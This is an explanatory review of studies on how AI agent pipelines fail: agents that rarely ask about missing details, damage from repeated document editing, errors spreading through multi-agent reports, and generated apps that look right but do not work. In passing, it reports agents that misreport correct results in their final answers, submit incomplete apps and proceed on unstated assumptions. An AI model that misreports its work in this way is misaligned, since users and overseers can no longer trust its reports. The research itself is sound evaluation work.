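Omitting details from a prompt does not always make the result worse. When Wen and colleagues removed the words "moderate-to-severe" from a question about a skin disease, DR Tulu discussed severe cases anyway and kept a perfect score. In another case, replacing the names of two chemicals with general terms raised the score from 0.59 to 0.84. Single examples like these are weak evidence about the average effect, but they show that an agent can sometimes recover a missing detail from the rest of the question.

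Wen and colleagues infer from the search records that agents given shortened questions relied more on what their models had learned in training. The agents' search terms drew less on the user's words, and more of them appeared in neither the question nor any document the agent had found. The agents also changed direction more often and found more new documents, but their later searches made no greater use of what they had found. If the battery agent assumes that its readers are American, for example, it may search for American products, and the pages it opens will seem to confirm its assumption.

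### Asking the user

The agents in these experiments rarely asked for the missing information, though that is the obvious remedy. With the shortest questions, DR Tulu and another specialised research agent asked for clarification at most 2% of the time, and GPT-5.4 asked 13% to 18% of the time. More often, the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. Sometimes they stated an assumption and carried on. Reports with a stated assumption usually lost more coverage than reports whose agents noticed nothing, perhaps because agents tend to notice a gap only when the question is very vague. Stating the assumption at least gives the reader a chance to see that the report is about something other than what they wanted.

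In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how much agents can make up for missing information by asking questions. They made 285 incomplete tasks by deleting one or two pieces of information from tasks in three existing benchmarks. Agents could then question a simulated user, a language model that knew the deleted facts and answered only questions about them. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark for using software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 100% of the complete versions of the tasks, 47% of the incomplete versions without asking, and 78% of them when it could ask.

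Pu and colleagues chose tasks in a way that exaggerates the difference between 100% and 47%. They kept only tasks that Opus 4.5 and two other models had already solved with complete instructions, and they filled half of the incomplete set with versions on which agents had failed every trial. The 31-point gain from asking is more informative because it comes from comparing the same incomplete tasks with and without a user to ask. All of these scores count a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds (pass@3), so a pipeline that makes one attempt and publishes the result would do worse.

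The gain was smaller or absent in other tests. In a simulated company, letting the models ask questions raised all five models' scores by only 4 to 7 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, where agents repair software, GPT-5.2 improved from 69% to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions in only 11% of its attempts and stayed at 79%.

Agents seem much more likely to ask about a gap when it is obvious. Pu and colleagues noticed that vague wording, such as "the file", often led agents to make a confident wrong assumption, whereas deleting the detail could alert them that something was missing. The table above shows the same pattern for goals. Agents asked in 31.8% of runs when the goal was missing, but in only 13.2% when it was ambiguous. "The five cheapest home batteries" has the worse kind of gap, because the phrase reads like a complete instruction.

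The two experiments appear to disagree about missing constraints because they use the word "constraints" differently. Pu and colleagues include thresholds and methods, such as what makes a customer a "top" customer, and an agent that needs a number can see that it doesn't have one. On their MCP-Atlas tasks with missing constraints, asking raised Opus 4.5's score from 37% to 78%. For Huang and colleagues, constraints are mostly limits on access, and an agent that hasn't been told about a ban can finish the job without noticing that anything is missing. Their agents asked a question in only 4.9% of runs with missing constraints, and Huang and colleagues estimated that answers would have raised success only from 0% to 3.2%.

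Huang and colleagues estimated that when the prompt left out goals, answering the agents' questions would raise the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6%. For each run in which the agent asked something, they substituted the average result of the same model and harness with the full brief. The estimate is optimistic about how much each answer would help, because it assumes that the user supplies everything that was missing and it ignores any rules the agent broke before asking. Even so, the estimated rate is less than half the 76.5% that agents achieved with full briefs, because in most runs they never asked.

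Whether an agent asks questions depends on the harness as well as the model. In the incomplete versions, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked questions in 47% of runs with a harness called NullClaw and in 3% with one called OpenClaw. A developer can therefore change how often a pipeline asks by switching harnesses, without waiting for a better model.

Each question an agent asks interrupts somebody, so asking more is not always better. Pu and colleagues varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user and measured the share of intermediate goals it reached on MCP-Atlas. With no special instruction, it asked 186 questions in 300 attempts and reached 62.6% of the goals. When the instructions described a user sitting beside it, waiting to help, it asked 80 more questions and gained only 2.3 points. When they described a busy executive, it asked 62 fewer and lost 6.6 points, so on average each question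 it dropped lowered the score by much more than each extra question raised it.

Some models tended to ask unnecessary questions, while others asked too few. An LLM judge found unnecessary questions in 38% of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked anything, the highest rate of the five models. Gemini 3 Flash was the most likely to ask too little, and it asked no questions on the software tasks.

The simulated user in these tests always knew the answer, but real users often don't. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this problem with bug reports, where removing details had lowered an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. They let a separate model ask questions before the agent began work, and counted a question as answerable if the original, complete report contained the answer. Answerable questions tended to be about things a user could observe, such as an error message, while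 questions about the program's internal state tended to be unanswerable. Asking more questions often did not help and sometimes made the results worse, apparently because useless answers added irrelevant material to the agent's context.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues then trained a small model to prefer questions that were both useful and answerable. Using its questions, the agent fixed 36.8% of the faults, about the same as with questions from the much larger GPT-5. This was 88% of its success rate with complete reports. The small model asked an average of 3.0 questions per fault, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. As in the other experiments, a language model played the user, so the result still needs testing with people.

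For the battery site, "Should the price include installation?" is a good question because most clients could answer it at once and the answer would change the ranking. "Which discharge rate should I assume?" might matter as much, but many clients couldn't answer it. Clients may not think of other requirements until they see a page. The researchers who used DR Tulu added most of their missing details after reading a report that disappointed them. If a pipeline publishes its first version, the client can add such details only after the site is online.

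## Experiments on how errors spread and whether checks catch them

A wrong price in the battery agent's working table can spread to everything the agent builds from the table, and each time the agent uses the table, it may also damage a correct entry. Researchers can measure both effects if they know the correct result, either because they started from a finished document or planted the error themselves.

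### Damage from repeated editing

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much of a document survives when a model edits it repeatedly. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents found online. They cover 52 professional domains, including accounting, Python programming, crystallography and sheet music.

The researchers paired each edit with its reverse, so they didn't have to write a correct answer for every edit. In one pair, the model must split a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge those files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger. Each pair is one round trip, so ten round trips make 20 edits. The model does each edit in a fresh session that also contains some irrelevant documents.

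A program written for each domain then compares the final document with the original and scores it from 0 to 100%. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps count for 40% each and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g can lower the score a lot.

The table shows the average scores for six of the 19 models. A large failure is a round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points.

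| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a large failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

After 20 edits, the three best models' scores had fallen by an average of 25%, and the average fall across all 19 models was 50%. The 25% is a loss on a weighted score and includes deletions, although Laban and colleagues describe it as corruption of 25% of document content. The weaker models mainly deleted material. In the strongest models, most of the loss came from material that was still there but wrong, which is probably harder for a reader to notice.

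Most round trips did little damage but a few did a great deal, so individual runs did not decline steadily the way the averages did. Large failures account for more than 80% of the total loss for every model, and 62% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had no large failures. Runs in the vending-machine test also tended to be either good or disastrous.

The large failures became less frequent as the runs went on. In the first round trip, 13.9% of GPT-5.4's runs had a large failure. At a constant rate, 78% of its runs would have had at least one after ten round trips, but only 55% did. One likely reason is that some documents are much harder than others, so the failures concentrate in those, as in METR's uneven tasks. Each document also had only five to ten different edits, so the later round trips repeated some edits the model had already done.

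Scores after a few edits poorly predicted scores after many. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20. Document size also mattered more as edits accumulated. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60% on those of about 10,000. Removing the irrelevant documents raised GPT-5.4's score in the main test from 71.5% to 77.8%.

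Four OpenAI models repeated the test as agents, with tools for reading files, writing files and running code. They scored an average of 6 points lower than the same models without tools, and GPT-5.4 scored 3 points lower. The agents could have changed single lines with code and left the rest of the file untouched, but they often wrote out files by hand. Using the tools also added a lot of text to their context. Laban and colleagues call their harness basic, and their test left out edits that a short program could do easily, so a better harness might produce a gain.

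Scores varied widely by type of document. In Python, 17 of the 19 models scored at least 98% after 20 edits, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 domains. An agent building a website might therefore damage the product descriptions while leaving the code intact. The scores are likely to become outdated quickly, since the versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 in the table are only 16 months apart.

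Round-trip scores do not translate directly into error rates for a pipeline. Some of the damage may come from the reverse edit, a step that pipelines seldom need. The reverse edit can also cancel an earlier mistake, in which case the score doesn't count it.

### Models that see their own mistakes

In DELEGATE-52, the model's context contained the damaged document but not the session in which the damage happened. An agent working in a loop usually has both. Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model makes more new mistakes when its context contains its old ones.

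In one experiment, models received a list that assigned a number to each of a set of common words. In each turn, the model was given one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning, and nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model in this test, Qwen3 32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

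Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, an effect of the long context. Accuracy fell further as they planted more errors in the history, an effect they call self-conditioning. They judged each answer against the previous total, so the drop came from new mistakes. They suggest that models learn in training to predict the likely continuation of a text, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more. Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning.

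Sinha and colleagues found that planted mistakes did not reduce the accuracy of the recent reasoning models they tested, which write out intermediate working before they answer. These 2025 models were doing simple addition, so the result may not hold for an agent whose context contains dozens of failed tool calls and abandoned plans.

A reasoning model that avoids self-conditioning can still publish a wrong price. If the wrong price is already in the table, the agent has no particular reason to look it up again, and it can do every later calculation correctly with that number.

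### Where errors enter

A mistake in the plan should be especially harmful if later work depends on it. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) tested three-agent chains made up of a planner, an executor and a critic, and concluded that the vast majority of unrepaired failures began with the planner. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude Sonnet model that the paper lists inconsistently as version 3.5 and version 4. Newer models have since replaced all of them.

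The experiment is weak evidence about plans. Its tasks were 673 multiple-choice questions, and the "plan" was the planner's answer. If all three agents answered wrongly, the scoring rule assigned the failure to the planner. A question too hard for every model therefore counted as a planning failure, even if the executor would have got it wrong without seeing the planner's answer. The paper does not report how many failures the rule assigned to each agent.

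On a set of exam questions, the planner was wrong 7% of the time when it was Gemini 2.5 Pro and 40% of the time when it was GPT-4o. The critics changed few answers. Depending on the model, they turned a wrong answer into a right one in 2.7% to 5.2% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 0.25% to 1.9%.

Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, had people label the individual steps of 1,000 real agent runs, which is a better way to find where errors start. The runs came from five models and contained 8,509 steps. Two people independently labelled each step as helpful, neutral or wrong, and agreed 89% of the time. In the two groups of tasks that involved searching for information, many of the first errors came at the first step, often because the agent wrote a tool call in the wrong format or started with a poor search strategy. In customer-service conversations, the first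 error tended to come later, when the agent broke a company rule or misunderstood a new request.

The most dangerous stage therefore depends on the task. It comes early in a pipeline that starts by searching for batteries and late in one that keeps receiving new instructions.

The number of decisions that the designer leaves to the agent may matter too. Narasimhan (2026), in *Less Is More*, compared three ways for a model to answer questions about a program's source code with an analysis tool called Joern. Using the same model, Qwen 2.5 72B, the three designs got these shares of the answers right:

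- 58.3% when the model filled in a short form and ordinary code turned the form into a query
- 43.3% when the model wrote the query itself
- 25.0% when the model worked as an agent and could take up to ten steps

The agent sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from a large set of results or kept exploring until it ran out of steps. In other runs it found the correct result but misreported it in its final answer. It never solved a task that the form-based design could not.

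The test was small, with 20 tasks and three attempts at each. Qwen 2.5 72B dates from 2024 and the other models were of similar age, so a current agent might do much better. Two of the other models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters and often failed to fill in the form correctly, so the form improved their scores over direct queries by only 3 to 5 points. Narasimhan also wrote the code behind the form to cover every task in the benchmark, which a designer could not do for unfamiliar requests. The agent's answers were harder to grade because they were ordinary text, but a looser standard raised its score only to 35.0%. Narasimhan points out that compounding errors would fit these results but that the experiment did not isolate them.

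### Checks at the end and checks between stages

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted false figures in a pipeline of four agents that writes financial reports. A researcher agent extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checks whether the text is consistent. Each agent receives only the previous agent's text.

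Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures across 140 questions immediately after the researcher's stage, changing amounts of money by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. They then ran the pipeline with no added check, with a check after the last agent, and with checks at all three handoffs. Every agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but an ordinary program did the added checks by comparing numbers with reference values.

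| | No added check | Check at the end | Checks between stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| False figures left in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no planted false figure | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score from an LLM judge (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar argue that the end check fails because the information needed to verify the claim is gone. Suppose the battery pipeline records the price of a 5-kilowatt-hour battery as €2,000 instead of €3,000. The analyst then calculates €400 per kilowatt-hour instead of €600, and the writer calls the battery the best value of the five. A reviewer would need the price, the capacity and the seller's page to find the mistake, but the sentence about value contains none of them.

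The measurements partly support this argument. Without access to the sources, GPT-4o flagged 72.0% of the false figures in the researcher's output but only 50.9% in the final report. A program with reference values recognised 91.9% in the researcher's output and 67.1% in the final report. Part of the decline may be harmless, though, because a check cannot find a false figure that the writer has left out.

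The end check in the main experiment achieved almost nothing because it could only flag false figures, and no agent came after it to correct them. The loss of information does not explain this result, since a program could still recognise two thirds of the false figures in the final reports of that earlier test. Because the end check repaired nothing, its c in the repair formula was zero, and the 2.3-point difference between the first two columns is probably just variation between runs. A real pipeline could respond to a failed end check by withholding the report or starting again, but Singh and Pawar tested neither.

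They also understate how much a late check can catch. The last of the three checks between stages caught 10.7% of the false figures, and from this they conclude that nearly 90% are beyond recovery by that point. But the 10.7% appears to be a share of all 346 planted figures, and only 24.6% of those were still in the text when the last check ran. It therefore caught roughly four in ten of the figures it could have caught.

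There is still a good case for checking early. The first check alone caught 75.4% of the false figures, and the other two raised the total only to 76.9%. When the first check runs, the figures are still in a simple form, next to the names of what they measure, and no later step has used them yet.

The checks attached corrections to the text with instructions for the next agent to use them, but in about a third of the cases the checks caught, the agent removed the false figure without adding the correct one. These gaps help explain the lower quality score. The judge graded only internal consistency, so a fluent report with a false figure could score higher than an accurate report with a figure missing.

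The 16.2% is probably better than an ordinary pipeline would achieve, because Singh and Pawar already had the correct values. A battery pipeline would have to reopen the sellers' pages to get them. Rereading the pages would catch a copying mistake but not an outdated page, which would show the same wrong value again. The experiment also covers only fairly large errors, planted in the numbers of one kind of report. A program that matches numbers would not detect that the agent had misunderstood "cheapest".

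### Self-checks and independent checks

The reviewer agent in the financial pipeline had no sources, so it could only judge whether the report made sense. Singh and Pawar also tested how well stronger models check without sources, asking four models to find the false figures right after the research stage. Llama 3 70B, the oldest, found 51.4% of them, and Qwen3.5 397B found 87.0%.

Qwen3.5 caught 98% of the altered percentages but only 86% of the altered dollar amounts. A company's costs could plausibly be 15% higher than they were, so a wrong amount may not look suspicious. The results may also overstate how well the models distinguish errors from correct content, since a model that flags nearly everything will catch nearly every error. Singh and Pawar report that their number-matching checks raised one false alarm in 266 interventions, but they give no such figure for the models.

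A check that can find an error may still miss its source. Fan and colleagues had 20 models grade every step of their human-labelled runs. The best, Gemini 3 Flash in its reasoning mode, agreed with people on 81.6% of the steps but correctly identified the first error in only 65.8% of the runs. That second figure includes runs in which both the model and the people found no error. GPT-5.2 scored between 57% and 61%, depending on the version, and most of the small models scored below 50%.

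If the reviewer notices that the battery ranking is wrong but not that the error began with a price, the agent may rewrite the ranking and leave the price as it was. The human labels also make grading steps look easier than it is. People marked every step that depended on a wrong step as wrong too, so a judge could get credit for flagging those later steps without finding the original error.

The judges rated too many steps as correct, much as Anthropic's early evaluator approved work after finding faults in it. Gemini 3 Flash had this bias even though it had produced none of the runs, so using a different model as the reviewer does not by itself remove leniency.

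Imperfect judges can help choose among several attempts. Fan and colleagues took eight runs of each task from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, and had DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode pick one. It picked a successful run for 56.6% of the tasks when it judged only whether the run as a whole had succeeded, and for 64.2% when it also graded the steps. Taking the most common answer gave 49.1%, and a perfect judge would have reached 77.4%. Using such a judge would improve a pipeline that can make eight attempts at each task, but more than a third of the published answers would still be wrong.

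Direct comparisons between self-review and review by another model are harder to interpret. In Barrak's study, pipelines with Gemini 2.5 Pro in all three roles got 93.5% of the exam questions and 99.2% of the programming questions right. With GPT-4o as the critic instead, the scores were slightly lower, at 92.4% and 98.4%. But GPT-4o was a much weaker model on these questions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the reviewer's independence from the effect of its ability. The Gemini pipelines also had few errors left to catch.

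None of these experiments had the same product checked by the model that made it, a different but equally capable model, and a person, so they cannot show how much a reviewer's independence helps. They do suggest that a reviewer's evidence matters a great deal. A program with reference values recognised 91.9% of the planted figures at the first stage, compared with 72.0% for GPT-4o without sources. Anthropic's evaluator clicked through the running program, which gave it better evidence than the building agent's opinion of its own work.

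A model may judge a document poorly even when it has the right document to compare it with. In their work on DELEGATE-52, Laban and colleagues tried general ways of comparing documents, including GPT-5.4 as an LLM judge. None explained more than 25% of the variation in the scores from programs written for each domain. Those programs extract parts such as ingredients or ledger entries and compare them one by one. Someone has to write such a program in advance for each kind of product, and it can check only what its author thought to include.

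### Restricting what the pipeline can make

Designers can make some mistakes impossible instead of catching them afterward. Barrak found that having agents pass on their answers in a fixed structure could raise accuracy. The largest gain, from 61.4% to 97.6%, was on programming questions with Claude in all three roles. A few pipelines lost accuracy, by at most 2.3 points, and results on logic questions changed little. The structured pipelines cost two to three times as much as a single model.

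The handoffs probably contributed little to the largest gain. In the structured pipelines, Claude's first answers to the programming questions were already right 96% of the time, compared with 54% when Claude answered alone. The first agent receives only the question, so these answers came before any handoff. A difference in the instructions or the answer format more likely explains the gain.

*PlanCompiler* (Harikumar, 2026) restricts the model much further. The model chooses from 25 prewritten blocks, such as one that reads a spreadsheet and one that filters its rows, and supplies their settings, but it writes no code. Before anything runs, a program checks that every block exists, that each block's output is the right type of input for the next, and that no required setting is missing. Ordinary software then joins the blocks and runs them without calling the model again.

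This restricted system succeeded on 278 of 300 data-processing tasks, compared with 202 for GPT-4.1 writing its own code and 187 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A task counted as a success only if all three attempts succeeded (pass^3). The restricted system used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and its model calls cost $0.36 in total, compared with $2.14 for GPT-4.1 and $18.39 for Claude.

The comparison favours the restricted system because Harikumar built the tasks around its prewritten blocks. About 45% of GPT-4.1's failures came from giving a column of counts a name such as "total" when the test required "count", the name the counting block always uses. The restricted system also failed 13 tasks over this name, because the model counted in a database query instead of using the block. If these failures counted as successes for both systems, the restricted system would score about 291 and GPT-4.1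 about 246, and the gap would shrink from 25 percentage points to 15.

The results also do not show that restriction works by stopping errors from compounding. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 76% of both the shortest and the longest tasks, and Claude did better on the longest tasks than on the shortest. Whatever caused most of their failures did not grow steadily with the number of steps.

In exchange for this reliability, the system can make only what its blocks allow. The blocks run in a single sequence without branches, and a plan cannot use the same block twice. The checks cover a plan's structure but not its meaning, so a filter that keeps the wrong rows will pass. In an early version, a task that asked for descending order could produce an ascending list without warning. Harikumar fixed this by making the sort direction a required setting.

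A battery pipeline could use the same approach by requiring a currency, a tax status, a date and a source address for every price. It could not then publish a price without a source, and a later check could reopen the page the price came from. It could still publish a wrong price with all four fields filled in. If the client asked for a calculator showing how soon each battery would pay for itself, the pipeline could not make one unless somebody had already written that block.

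## Tests of finished products: apps and websites

The experiments so far each isolate one cause of failure. Tests of finished products measure the combined effect, because researchers ask for a whole app and then try to use it. To pass such a test, the battery website would have to open in a browser and let visitors sort the batteries by price and reach the sellers' pages. If it collected email addresses for price alerts, it would also have to keep strangers from reading them. Someone looking at the home page could tell very little about whether the sorting worked and nothing about whether the email addresses were protected.

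### Clicking through finished apps

In *Vibe Code Bench*, Tran, Nashold and colleagues (2026) had 16 models build web apps from written specifications, and then had an agent use each app as a customer would. The main results cover 50 specifications. Each usually has nine or ten workflows, which list actions to take and results to check. One example specification describes Zeeter, an invented social network that limits posts to 280 characters. In one of its workflows, the agent tries to publish 281 letters, checks that the app refuses, and then publishes 280.

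The specifications are short and avoid technical language, but they contain much more than a one-sentence prompt. The workflows test only features that the specification states or that an engineer would infer from it, so unstated requirements explain few of the failures. Every model also received several pages of standing instructions, which specified the software to build with and required the model to test the app before submitting it. Each model had up to five hours and could use a browser, a command line, a database, and test versions of email and payment services.

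If an app doesn't start, it fails all its workflows. Otherwise, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carries out each workflow in a browser and marks every action as a pass or a fail. A workflow passes if at least 90% of its actions pass, so one with fewer than ten actions can't have any failed actions, and one with ten to 19 can have only one. An app's score is the share of its workflows that pass.

GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest average score, 61.8%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 57.6%. Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning came last with 1.2%. Apps that connected to outside services were much harder to build. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 71% on apps that needed no email or payments and 30% on apps that needed both. Only seven apps needed both, but the average across all 16 models fell by a similar proportion, from 34% to 13%.

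The scores depend on the LLM judge, so Tran and colleagues had three people check 18 of the apps by hand. The people agreed with one another on 89% to 94% of the actions, and Sonnet 4.5 agreed with them on 86%. GPT-5.2 agreed with them on only 36%, so the scores would have been unreliable with GPT-5.2 as the judge.

### Apps that mostly work or hardly work at all

The top five models passed about 56% of workflows, but 12.8% of their apps scored zero and 8.8% got full marks. If every workflow had the same independent chance of passing, fewer than 0.1% of apps with nine or ten workflows would score zero, and fewer than 1% would get full marks. The scores tend to cluster in two groups, one low and one high, and Tran and colleagues found this pattern especially in the strongest models.

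One likely reason is that workflows in the same app depend on the same parts. Almost every Zeeter workflow begins by creating an account. If the sign-up form is broken, the agent can't reach the search or the comments, so those workflows fail even if both features work. Some specifications are also much harder than others, which would spread the scores even if the workflows shared no parts. Either way, the failures are correlated, as they were in the long editing runs.

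Better models scored higher mainly because fewer of their apps scored zero. GPT-5.2 had nine zeros and six perfect apps out of 50, while GPT-5.2-Codex had 14 zeros and one perfect app. Most of the top five models' apps (78%) scored between zero and full marks, meaning they did some of what the specification required.

Tran and colleagues also classified the failed workflows in apps that had started:

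- a feature from the specification was missing: 46.7%
- sign-up, login or user roles didn't work: 20.4%
- the app blocked an action that it should have allowed: 14.8%
- part of the page was missing or the agent couldn't navigate to it: 6.0%
- the app stored or processed data wrongly: 1.9%
- other: 10.2%

These are shares of failed workflows, so a single broken login that makes ten workflows fail may count ten times. They also cover all 16 models, and the weak models contributed more of the failures, so the list doesn't show what usually goes wrong with the best models. Agents often submitted apps without features listed in the specification, even though most had plenty of time left. On average, GPT-5.3-Codex used 76 minutes of its five hours and Opus 4.6 used 21.

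Models that used the browser more while building tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.72 across the 16 models. GPT-5.2 made 26 browser calls per app and GPT-5.2-Codex made nine. Tran and colleagues interpret these calls mainly as self-testing, which would fit Anthropic's experience with an evaluator that clicked through the program. But a more capable model may both test more and write better code. Three of the lower-scoring models couldn't view pages as images, so their browser checks were less informative.

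The result also depends on chance. When Tran and colleagues had three models each build six of the apps five times, the scores varied much more between builds than between gradings of the same build. One set of apps built by Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 38% over repeated gradings, while the model's five new builds from the same specifications averaged 19%.

Scores have risen quickly since the paper appeared. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the 3 December leaderboard on Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026) with 83.5%, averaging $22 and 41 minutes per app. The next seven models score between 77.5% and 80.9%. The benchmark's version number has changed, so these scores may not be strictly comparable with the 61.8% in the paper, but the gain is too large to dismiss. The 83.5% average doesn't show how many apps pass every test. Almost none would pass if nearly every app had one or two broken workflows,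 but about four in five could if the failures were concentrated in a few bad apps.

### Appearance and function

In *UI2App*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) scored the appearance and behaviour of apps separately. Six models received screenshots of 95 open-source web apps, with no description of what the buttons did, and had to write working versions. A program compared the layout, text and colours of each result with those of the original. An LLM judge rated the interactions that the screenshots implied, giving more weight to those that must carry information between pages, as a shopping cart does.

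The table shows how many apps could be built and opened after up to three repair attempts. The two scores run from 0 to 100 and cover only the apps that opened.

| Model | Apps that opened | Appearance | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 71.3 | 36.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.9% | 74.8 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.2% | 70.7 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 82.1% | 71.3 | 18.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 72.2 | 25.6 |
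| GLM-4.6V | 52.6% | 63.0 | 8.7 |

Five of the six models scored within about four points of one another on appearance, but their interaction scores ranged from 8.3 to 36.8. Gemini's apps looked closest to the originals but tied for the worst interaction score.

Chen and colleagues tested different models' versions of an online shop by putting a T-shirt in the cart and then opening the cart page. Before the test, the versions by Sonnet, GPT-5.4 and Gemini all showed an ordinary empty cart. Afterwards, Sonnet's version listed the shirt and updated the total. In GPT-5.4's version, the counter at the top of the page changed to 1, but the cart page still showed an empty cart. In Gemini's version, nothing changed. When the task was to make a musical keyboard, four of the models drew it convincingly but produced no sound, GLM's version didn't build, and only Kimi K2.5 made one that could be played.

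The low interaction scores partly reflect how little the models were told. A model can match a screenshot by drawing a cart button that does nothing, and a written request for a working shop would probably get better results. The models also wrote the files without trying the app, and the only feedback they got was about failed builds. The judge read the code and looked at screenshots instead of clicking, but on 45 apps that people clicked through, it ranked the six models in the same order as they did. So the scores may exaggerate how often an ordinary pipeline produces dead buttons. They are better evidence that a reviewer can't tell from an app's appearance whether its buttons work.

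Failed builds were much easier to notice. After the repair attempts, 101 of the 570 apps still didn't build or open, and GLM-4.6V accounted for 45 of them. Most web apps use packages, which are pieces of ready-made code that the builder declares in a list and the computer then installs. The commonest causes of failure were:

- using an icon that the icon package didn't contain, often a company logo (35%)
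- replacing the project's package list with one that named packages or versions that don't exist (25%)
- using a package without declaring it (11%)

In one case, GLM-4.6V declared react-calendar as a dependency but wrote code that used a different package, react-big-calendar. The build failed because react-big-calendar was never installed. Code that refers to a single icon that doesn't exist can also stop an app from building.

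A failed build produces an error message that the harness can send back to the model. With these messages, the share of GPT-5.4's apps that opened rose from 68% to 83%. But the cart that stayed empty produced no error message, so the repair stage never addressed it.

### Three commercial services

*From Prompt to Product* (Ortiz, Hill and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial services that generate apps from prompts. In September 2025, Replit, Bolt and Firebase Studio produced 288 apps from 96 prompts. The prompts covered fields such as healthcare, law and education, and some were deliberately ambiguous.

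A program then visited each app to check that the server answered and that something appeared on the page. It classed 75 of the 288 apps, or 26%, as failures. (The paper's separate rates for the three services work out to 73 failures in total.) The program did not test whether any feature worked, so the share of apps with something wrong could be much higher.

However, before checking the apps, the researchers moved the code from the three services to the hosting platform of Quome, the company that employed the researchers and funded the study. A program identified each app's type, added the files needed to start it and launched it. Some apps also needed a database or access keys, which the researchers added by hand. An app that had worked on Replit could have broken during the move, so the 26% is not the rate that customers of these services would have seen. The move can't explain the failure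 of a few Bolt and Replit apps that contained no code at all.

The check's results also differed from people's reports about which service was most dependable. The check passed 84% of the Firebase apps, 75% of the Replit apps and 65% of the Bolt apps. The people who tried to open the apps reported success at nearly the same rate for all three, between 65% and 68%.

After screening out careless responses, Ortiz and colleagues had ratings from 205 people with varied backgrounds. Each person used one app for a short task and rated it from 1 to 5, did the same with a second app made from the same prompt, and then compared the two. The researchers counted ratings only for apps that appeared on the screen.

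People barely distinguished the services when they rated one app at a time. Average ratings were 3.92 to 3.96 for clarity and 3.68 to 3.85 for ease of use, with Replit highest and Firebase lowest. When people compared two apps, the order reversed. Firebase won 42.5% of its comparisons on ease of use and Replit won 26.0%; the rest were losses or ties. Firebase also came first on trust and both measures of appearance, though the differences were small.

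Ortiz and colleagues conclude that side-by-side comparison is the only reliable way to rank such apps. Their results show that it reveals clearer preferences, but these may not be accurate. The study has no independent measure of which app worked better, and people may trust the better-looking one. Someone who orders an app from a pipeline usually gets only one, like the raters who gave all three services nearly the same marks.

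### Security warnings and real flaws

None of these tests checked whether the apps protected their users' data. Andročec (2026) examined this in 400 apps in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*. He wrote 100 specifications, from a page that greets visitors by name to platforms with several kinds of user. Two coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.5, each built two apps from every specification, one from a prompt with only the specification and a request for a runnable app, and one from a prompt that added a paragraph of security requirements, such as protecting stored passwords, checking what users type in, and preventing users from opening one another's records.

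Of the 400 apps, 386 could be built and started. That is a much better rate than in the older test of commercial services, but many of these apps were simple, and Andročec did not test whether their features worked.

He ran the same security scanners on every app to check for known warning signs, such as a missing browser protection or a package version with a published weakness. After he set aside 832 probable false alarms, 6,721 findings remained, about 17 per app. He did not confirm that an attacker could exploit any of them, so we can't tell from the total how many of the apps were unsafe. We can still compare the two prompts, because the scanners were the same for both.

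| | Without security paragraph | With security paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per app | 20.1 | 13.5 |
| High-severity findings in the apps' own code | 103 | 54 |
| High-severity warnings about packages | 198 | 344 |
| Packages declared per app | 3.1 | 6.4 |

Adding the paragraph to the prompt cut the number of findings by about a third with both agents. Most of the improvement came from routine settings, such as the security instructions that a site sends to the browser. The agents could evidently set these but often didn't until the prompt required it.

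The same paragraph roughly doubled the number of packages, and high-severity warnings also increased. In the JavaScript apps, the number of these warnings per package hardly changed, so the increase came from having more packages. Andročec traced most of the new warnings to three packages for storing data and protecting passwords. All 67 apps that used at least one of the three had high-severity package warnings, while the 12 apps that used only certain alternatives had none. The agents chose the packages themselves, so this comparison is suggestive but isn't a controlled test.

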